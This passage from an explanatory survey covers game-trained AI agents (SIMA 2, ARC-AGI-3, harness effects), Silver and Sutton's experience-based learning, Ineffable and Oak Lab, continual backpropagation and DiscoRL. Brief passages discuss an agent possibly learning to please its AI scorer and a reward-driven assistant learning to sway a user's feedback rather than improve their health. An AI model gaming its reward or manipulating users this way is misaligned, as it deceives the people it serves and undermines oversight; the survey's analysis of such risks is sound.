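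The lead over mathematics is much less secure, at 1.19 percentage points, or about 110 correct answers out of 9,300. Creus Castanyer and colleagues put the 95% range at 0.38 to 2.02 points, but this accounts only for chance in which problems were on the test. They trained each version once, and a second run could easily differ by a point.

The lead also depends on the limit on answer length. It appears at a limit of about 32,000 tokens. At 16,000 there is no clear difference, and at 8,000 and 2,000 the mathematics-trained model does better. At the longest limit, the game-trained model also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.7% against 74.2%), though this difference could be due to chance.

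Part of the improvement from game training may come from the model finishing more of its answers within the token limit. Before training, the model reached the longest limit in 22.6% of attempts. After game training, it did so in 6.5%, and its average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this doesn't explain why game training did better.

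The three kinds of training were also not quite equal. The mathematics run used the same 100 problems throughout and soon stopped improving on them, while every game task could generate new situations. A game also involves far more decisions than a single answer. The untrained model averaged about 73 turns per episode across GlyphBench's standard tasks. A larger and more varied set of mathematics problems might have reversed the order.

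Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the game-trained model on MathArena, a collection of problems from recent mathematics competitions, and on two versions of SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software projects.

| Test | Before | After game training | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 78.55% | 78.42% | −2.46 to +2.19 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −4.80 to 0.00 points |
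| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 7.99% | 8.85% | −1.56 to +3.30 points |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero. Game training helped on Reasoning Gym, the most game-like test, which consists of short puzzles with exact rules, but it made no clear difference on the practical test of repairing software.

All these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models. The DeepSeek model in SPIRAL, which had the best reasoning scores at the start, gained least. If this pattern holds, games would add little to models that have already had extensive RL on mathematics and code. Alternatively, large models may need harder games than tic-tac-toe, but nobody has published a comparable experiment with large models. For small models, the evidence suggests that games are a useful part of training, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, because mathematics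 training produced nearly the same result.

### SIMA 2 in virtual worlds

Text games leave out most of what made Minecraft difficult for the earlier agents, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. SIMA 2, an agent from DeepMind, plays 3D video games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describes how it built the agent in three stages:

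1. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also accepts images.
2. It trained the model to imitate recordings of people playing, with written instructions such as "Craft a stone axe". It mixed in ordinary pretraining data and some examples in which another Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue.
3. It used RL on tasks that a program could check, for example by reading a message on the screen.

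The resulting agent can discuss what it is doing and work out indirect instructions. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. In the games used for training, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its 2024 predecessor, and nearly as often as human players.

Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the team had put considerable effort into the instructions. This is good evidence that acting in such worlds requires practice or demonstrations as well as general knowledge. However, most of SIMA 2's training data were human recordings, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of RL.

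The training also reduced the model's performance outside games. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on AIME problems and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. These are relative changes, so a 15.4% loss would turn a score of 80% into about 68%. The SIMA Team calls the losses modest. Practice at games had improved mathematics scores in the smaller text experiments, but SIMA 2's much larger amount of training on key presses and mouse movements lowered them.

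The team tested SIMA 2 on Minecraft and on ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, neither of which it had trained on. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game and succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task. People who knew video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first attempts at 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team thinks the agent is approaching this level, but warns against a direct comparison. People failed mostly because they ran out of time, while the agent explored badly. People also learned the basics of a new game within two or three tasks.

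SIMA 2, following a person's instructions, also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game with an unfamiliar suction tool. It worked out from the on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button. This is a wider kind of transfer than XLand's agents showed, since they had recombined a short list of familiar parts. But most of the new games had menus, tools and resources much like those in SIMA 2's training.

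### Learning from its own play

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human recordings. One Gemini model uses the screen image to propose a task the agent could probably do. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and a second Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, its average score passed 50 on every task and exceeded that of experienced players overall. The same Gemini model scored the agent in training and in this test, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. Better evidence comes from a separate trial in which a person directed the agent through the game. The improved agent got much further than the original and built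 a shelter within an hour.

This approach could remove an obstacle OpenAI met in Universe, where most of the games had no reward. A model that judges success from video can provide a reward for almost any task, although less reliably than a program that reads the score.

The number of available worlds also limits training, and DeepMind's Genie models generate new ones. Genie is a world model, trained on video, that predicts the next image from the previous ones and the player's latest action. The first Genie, in 2024, learned from videos of 2D platform games with no record of the players' button presses. It inferred a small set of possible actions by comparing successive images. Genie 2 generated 3D scenes later that year, and Genie 3, in August 2025, could respond in real time. A user describes a place in words or supplies a picture, and can then walk around in it.

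The SIMA Team let its agent practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The practice also raised its scores on most of a separate set of tasks in generated natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

The tasks mainly involved navigation, which doesn't require an accurate simulation of how objects behave. Generated worlds provide scenery more convincingly than reliable physics. A world learned from video may get the strength of a rope or the effect of a tool wrong, and an agent could learn to depend on the mistake, as robots sometimes do in conventional simulators.

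SIMA 2 also has a short memory because it must respond quickly. It still has difficulty with long tasks and precise control, and it remained well behind people in combat.

### The argument that AI cannot beat a new game

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a 2026 argument by Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and his colleagues. They say that famous victories in games gave a misleading impression of progress towards general AI. In their view, RL agents may fail when a game changes slightly, and planning programs such as AlphaZero need a fast, accurate simulator. Both objections are consistent with the earlier experiments.

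They are just as sceptical of language models, which play unfamiliar games badly. These models have read a great deal of text but have seen few sequences of game states and actions. They argue that the models' successes in famous games often depend on software built for the particular game.

Togelius and colleagues propose, as a better standard, that an AI should learn a new game about as quickly as a skilled person, perhaps in tens of hours. They also regard programming as a kind of game, which AI does well at because it has trained on it so much. They think an AI that can't cope with a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world.

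A test called ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, soon contradicted much of their argument about language models.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, abstract, turn-based games on a grid. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls it a more direct test of learning unfamiliar rules than most collections of games, since it gives no instructions in words. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from an early version, each with 8 to 10 levels that introduced new rules as the player advanced. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the designers also wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines learn, so a model loses points for using too many actions. A model that learned by trying everything millions of times, as DQN did, would score almost nothing.

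When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the leading models scored under 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called it the only test of general agents that AI had not yet largely mastered. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup and 62.7% in another, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

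GPT-6 Astra did this by writing down each game's rules as logical statements in its own shorthand. These statements formed a small world model in words and symbols, which it built while playing, without any change to its weights. MuZero, by contrast, needed millions of games to learn a world model of one game.

The ability is recent and uneven. ARC Prize's *Results* shows two models scoring far higher on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of fixed puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, scored 81.7% and 2.6%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. Models seem to be much better at solving a fully visible puzzle than at discovering what the puzzle is.

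Other new games have proved harder. In August 2026, *DiG-bench* introduced 70 games with hidden rules. Counting the best model's result on each game, the models together scored 57 out of 70, and 9 out of 20 in the two most difficult groups. At least one person had beaten each game on a first attempt, though some attempts took more than an hour. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test doesn't penalise exploration. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was told the rules, its results were consistent with the idea that discovering them is the main difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra and the other November models came out after these tests.

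### The model and the software around it

A language model can't press a button or remember an earlier request by itself, so a program called a harness sends it the state of the game, passes its chosen action to the game, and controls how much of its earlier work is sent back to the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from the same weights in different harnesses.

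ARC Prize describes its standard harness as minimal and the same for every company. It lets the model keep notes as it plays. The adapted harness uses features that the model's developer designed. These preserve the model's reasoning between actions and condense old material when a conversation becomes too long.

| Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official harness at the time, reasoning discarded after each action | 7.8% |
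| GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | adapted | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz gives the standard scores for the November models in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

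Changing either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed shows how much each contributes. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted harness added 37 points. With the standard harness, the change from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added about 8 points. The earlier rise from 7.8% is harder to divide between model and harness because the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol had discarded the model's reasoning. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether that was fair. OpenAI argued that every test measures a model together with its setup, while ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for everyone.

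Both positions are reasonable, but the adapted harness doesn't explain away the result. It gives the model better access to its earlier thinking and contains no knowledge of any particular game. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. Even the scores in the standard harness, 70% and 79%, are far above those from March.

Other harnesses help by changing how the model plays. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first interim prize in its open competition to a small open-source model that converts the state of the game into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. This turns an unfamiliar game into a programming problem, and language models have had far more training in programming.

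Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft and the dungeon game NetHack, provides a clearer comparison. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same memory and advice but showed it the game in three different ways. It earned 0.3% of the maximum reward with a list of coordinates, 3.7% with images and 11.4% with GlyphBench's character grids. The way the harness presents a position can therefore greatly affect a model's score.

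They also compared a basic harness, which shows the model its recent history, with one that maintains a map and a plan and adds strategic advice for each floor. With more thinking time, Sol's score levelled off near 11% in the basic harness but reached 15.8% in the richer one. Replacing Sol with GPT-6 Astra, in the richer harness with maximum thinking time, more than tripled the score to 51.4%, although Astra played only one game and the other figures are averages of five. Part of Astra's skill came from the written advice, which told it, for example, when to stop gathering resources and go down to the next floor.

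Pokémon attracted more public attention. Anthropic's Claude began playing Pokémon Red on a public livestream in February 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May. Both models received information from the game's memory as well as the screen, whereas SIMA 2 gets none from memory. Gemini's software also maintained a map and could call on other copies of the model to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. This is the kind of help Togelius and colleagues have in mind. The web is also full of Pokémon guides, so finishing the game shows persistence over a very long task but is little evidence of an ability to learn an unfamiliar game.

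Their argument about language models is therefore out of date for short, turn-based games with exact rules, but it still applies to video games that require quick reactions and many hours of learning. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes far less time to learn than the tens of hours they allow, and the player has no time limit between moves. SIMA 2 had to act in real time and remained unreliable in unfamiliar games.

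It is also unclear how the November models became so good at discovering rules. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that developers can train directly for a test once they know its form, and companies rarely publish which environments they use for RL. If they trained their models on thousands of similar invented games, the high scores would be weaker evidence of general learning ability, but stronger evidence that practice on many games carries over to new ones.

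## New attempts to learn from experience alone, 2025–2026

The most capable game-playing agents of 2026 started from models pretrained on human text. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton proposed that agents learn mostly from their own experience instead. By July 2026, each had founded a company to pursue a version of this programme. The companies differ on whether that experience should come from a simulator.

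### Four changes to how agents learn

In mathematics, programming and science, Silver and Sutton argued, models had nearly used up the human data that could still improve them, and no such data contains discoveries that nobody has made. They proposed four changes:

1. An agent should have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas chatbots mostly start each conversation afresh. A health assistant could then learn whether its advice in March improved the user's sleep by June.
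2. It should act on the world directly, for example by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory, as well as exchanging text with people.
3. Its rewards should come from the measured consequences of its actions.
4. It should be free to develop ways of reasoning that it hasn't copied from people.

The third change addresses rewards like those in InstructGPT, where people judge an answer before anyone acts on it. An expert reading a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. If the expert undervalues an unusual recipe, the agent learns to avoid it, so the expert's judgement limits what the agent can discover.

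The argument for the fourth change is historical. An agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics to solve a physical problem, and it would have needed experiments to discover where those mechanics fail.

Silver and Sutton's claim that progress from human data alone was slowing has held up only in part, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen about seven times faster than before. However, they don't argue that developers should discard human data. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. They also point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience.

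### A reward that users can steer

An agent that maximises one fixed measurement, such as profit or heart rate, would not be much use as a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward itself a neural network. It would take in what the agent observes and what the user says, and output a single number:

reward = f(measurements from the world, the user's goal and feedback)

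Training would then have two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the current reward. At the upper level, the user's reported satisfaction adjusts how the network combines the measurements.

Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward starts as 0.5 × (daily steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8). A day with 20,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 1.375, while a day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 1, so the agent pushes the user to walk more and sleep less. When the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level changes the weights to 0.1 for steps and 0.9 for sleep. The first day now earns 0.875 and the second still earns 1, so the agent starts recommending the second.

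This way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much damage. But the upper level again depends on human opinion, so an agent might learn to influence the user's reports instead of improving the user's health. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning unlike human reasoning could be harder to interpret.

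### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Its plan is stricter than the essay's proposal and close to a pure form of the sufficiency claim. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that uses no pretraining or imitation and learns only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first investment round. The company expects its learner to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them, according to Google Cloud's announcement of their computing contract (2026).

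In April 2026 Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British government fund. Quartz (2026) reports that this was Europe's largest seed round (a new company's first major investment). In September the company added six "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026). Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar is a sobering precedent for learning from scratch, because it played far worse without human data.

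Part of Ineffable's early work is on hardware. NVIDIA, which is helping to design the company's systems, says that an RL system has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops. This puts more strain on memory and on the connections between chips than pretraining does.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable had no product in June. The company's announcements through September concerned money, staff and computers, and contained no experimental results. FastAIJobs listed a job at the company working on "Simulated Universes", which suggests that it intends to build its training worlds in software.

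The case for the company therefore rests on earlier work. Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games. Its Elo rating was over 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. This comparison overstates the benefit of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same design but started from human games, was rated 4,858, about 330 points below AlphaGo Zero.

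Even if Ineffable's learner needed no human answers, it would still depend on the engineers who choose what its world contains and what earns a reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) ranks training methods by how much they still need people during learning, from a human judgement for every example to experience that nobody designed. It treats who made the original data, tools and environments as a separate matter.

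### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need new ideas.

Oak Lab starts from the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in a 2023 talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*. The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't store the best response to every situation, so it does better to keep adjusting to the one it currently faces.

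A toy example shows the advantage of continuing to learn. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its forecast of tomorrow's temperature, and the temperature alternates between 0° and 10° every 100 days. The best fixed forecast is 5°, with a squared error of 25 every day. An agent that moves its forecast halfway to the latest temperature each day is wrong by about 10° after a change, then by 5°, 2.5° and so on, and its squared error averages only 1.3. An agent that could learn the 100-day schedule would do better, but the hypothesis is that the world always has more patterns than the agent can store.

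More computing power would not necessarily remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* studies agents that are part of the environment they are learning about. Such an agent is always smaller than its world, however much capacity it has.

A simulator is also far smaller than the world, so Sutton and Javed think that training on simulated or other artificial data repeats the mistake of learning in advance. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If they are right, the objection applies to Ineffable's simulated worlds as well as to human text.

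But an agent can adapt without changing its weights. DeepMind's AdA learned hidden rules using its memory, and GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as it played. The robots that crossed mountains with policies trained in simulation are also a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis. Sutton and Javed's argument is stronger for agents that have to work for years, because notes and memory fill up and the original training goes out of date.

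Sutton has outlined a design for such an agent. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes three features: every part of the agent keeps learning, each weight has its own learning speed that the agent tunes from experience, and the agent continually builds higher-level concepts. It builds them in five steps. A kitchen robot, for example, might do the following:

1. It finds a useful feature of its observations, such as whether it is holding a cup.
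2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns a policy for the task, which ends when the cup is in its hand.
4. It learns to predict what following that policy will lead to.
5. It plans with "pick up the cup" as a single step instead of hundreds of small movements.

Oak Lab's algorithms also learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. DQN relied on a memory of a million frames. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fill 13 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together draw about 9,000 watts, or 450 times the target.

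### Continual backpropagation

Ordinary neural networks are badly suited to endless learning. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. It scored 89% on an early task, but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. The tasks hadn't become harder, so the drop meant that the network had become worse at learning.

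A new network has small, varied random weights, which give training many possible features to use. During long training, some units stop responding to any input, others become redundant, and weights grow so large that further updates barely change the result. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task erases what the network learned from an old one.

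Continual backpropagation keeps adding fresh units. Alongside normal training, it maintains a usefulness score u for every hidden unit i:

uᵢ ← ηuᵢ + (1 − η) × |hᵢ| × Σₖ|wᵢₖ|

Here hᵢ is the unit's output, the wᵢₖ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and η, which is close to 1, makes the score a running average. A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and weights of 0.01 and 0.02 scores only 0.06, because it barely affects the next layer.

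From time to time the algorithm replaces the least useful unit among those that have had enough time to learn. The new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. In one experiment the algorithm replaced 1 in 100,000 units per update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

With this addition, the network kept its ability to learn over thousands of image tasks. The team also trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the floor's friction every two million steps. Ordinary PPO got worse over time, while a version with continual backpropagation and a penalty on large weights kept learning well.

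The experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and simpler remedies, including the penalty alone, also reduced the loss. The experiments tested whether a network could learn the next task, not whether it remembered earlier ones. Sutton therefore went beyond the published evidence when he claimed in the Sequoia podcast that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm.

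### DiscoRL and machine-made learning rules

The best recent technical result for Silver's side came from DeepMind before he left. In October 2025 Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in Nature. People had designed the update rules of DQN, PPO and MuZero. In this project, called DiscoRL, a second neural network learned the update rule from the experience of many agents:

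1. An agent plays a game. Its network outputs a policy, some ordinary value estimates, and extra predictions whose meaning nobody has defined.
2. The second network, or meta-network, reads the agent's recent outputs and rewards and sets targets for the policy and the extra predictions.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several such updates, the program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agent's rewards, and changes it in the direction that helps.

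The researchers ran this process on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with the resulting rule, Disco57, outscored those trained with any earlier method, including MuZero, on the same games. Finding the rule took about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on the whole set. The undefined predictions contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, that the policy and value estimates lacked.

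More importantly, Disco57 beat existing methods without any adjustment on the Procgen games, which had played no part in its discovery. Rules discovered on more environments, up to 103, also worked better on unfamiliar ones. Varied training had also helped XLand's agents, but by improving their skills rather than the way they learn.

DiscoRL supports Silver and Sutton's belief that experience can replace some of researchers' ingenuity. Each new agent still started from random weights and learned one game, so DiscoRL doesn't give game agents the breadth they lack. Ineffable will probably continue this work, since Oh now leads RL there.

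### The opposing positions

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who worked on Universe, considers the early concentration on games a mistake. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, because the aim was something like an accountant that deals with the real world. He also thought Universe had come too early because its agents lacked the knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining, and that later agents that operate computers succeeded because they had it.

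Karpathy also rejects the comparison with animals that learn from experience. A zebra can run soon after birth, so it can't have learned to run by trial and error. Evolution supplied most of that skill, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. He is critical of current RL too, and compared learning from one final reward to sucking supervision through a straw.

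Yann LeCun agrees with Silver and Sutton that language models won't be enough, but he expects AI to learn mostly through prediction rather than reward, as in his cake comparison. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, uses this approach. It learned from over a million hours of video by predicting abstract summaries of the hidden parts of each clip instead of their pixels. Meta then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of actions.

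To act, the robot receives a picture of the goal. It imagines many sequences of actions a, and chooses the one that minimises

distance = |predicted summary after a − summary of the goal picture|

The system carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, with no reward and no practice there. These are simple tasks, and many goals, such as a correct diagnosis, can't be shown in a picture. LeCun would use RL mainly to correct the model when a plan doesn't produce the expected result.

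Other researchers expect pretraining followed by RL to be sufficient. According to The Decoder, some people at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI have this kind of confidence in language models. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel in May 2025 that existing methods could automate most office work even if algorithms stopped improving, provided that companies collected enough suitable training data. On this view, human text is an easy starting point, and there is no reason for a system to learn the same knowledge again from experience.

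The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen their case considerably. When Ineffable announced its work with NVIDIA, Silver said that researchers had largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what people know, and now faced the harder one of building systems that discover new knowledge. Language models have since proved theorems that no person had proved, so starting from human knowledge does not prevent discovery, at least in mathematics. Silver could reply that it still limits how far a system can go, as AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master suggests, although Master was already far stronger than any person.

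### What a simulated world would have to contain

A learner with no human data can only acquire skills that its world rewards. To learn language, it would need a world with several agents that know different things and gain by sharing them. Even then, human-like language may not appear. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Satwik Kottur and colleagues rewarded two agents when one worked out the properties of an object that only the other could see. The agents quickly invented codes that worked in training but failed on new combinations of familiar properties, unless the researchers restricted the vocabulary and the agents' memory.

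A richer world might force agents to develop grammar, but it would not teach them English. Before the agents could answer a question, people would have to teach them a human language or decode the agents' own, and either would require some of the human data that the plan leaves out.

Science is harder to simulate, because a simulator contains only the laws its programmers wrote. An agent in a world with Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but it could never discover relativity. It might also discover the programmers' shortcuts, such as letting objects overlap slightly when they touch. To learn anything new about nature, it would eventually need real laboratories. Silver and Sutton note that physical experiments take time, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. Mathematics and computer science don't have this problem, because a computer can contain all their rules.

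### The cost of repeating evolution

Ineffable's investors point out that intelligence has arisen without human data before. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues observe that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate, only agents acting in the world with survival as the feedback. This is a good argument that the route exists, but it doesn't establish how many resources it would take.

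Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report on biological anchors. She multiplied the number of animals alive at a typical time, mostly tiny worms, by the computation in each nervous system and by the roughly one billion years since neurons appeared:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra also estimated that one human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ over about 30 years. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so repeating all of human history with ready-made human brains would take at most about 10³⁵ operations. The table converts these figures into money at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, roughly the recent cost of renting AI chips.

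| What is repeated | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One human life to about age 30 | 10²⁴ | $1 million |
| All human lives so far | 10³⁵ | about 1,000 years of world economic output |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | about a billion years of world economic output |

Training compute would take about 21 years to grow from the 10²⁶ operations of early 2025 to 10⁴¹ if it kept growing at its average rate for 2010 to 2024. These figures don't include the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment.

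Engineers could be much more efficient than evolution, which was not directed at intelligence and used most of this computation on worms. Natural selection also acts on little information from each animal, only whether it survived and how many offspring it had, while a training algorithm can calculate how to change every weight in a network. Nobody knows how much computation this would save. A millionfold reduction would still leave 10³⁵ operations, and it would take a reduction by a factor of about 10¹⁵ to bring the total within reach of today's largest training runs.

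Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. We therefore can't infer from our history that a second attempt of the same size would succeed.

The estimate for a single life is much more encouraging, because 10²⁴ operations is already feasible. But a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped and has people to learn from, and a learner from scratch would need substitutes for both. DiscoRL is an early attempt to replace part of what evolution supplied, the rule by which a brain learns. Ineffable has not yet described a substitute for the people who teach.
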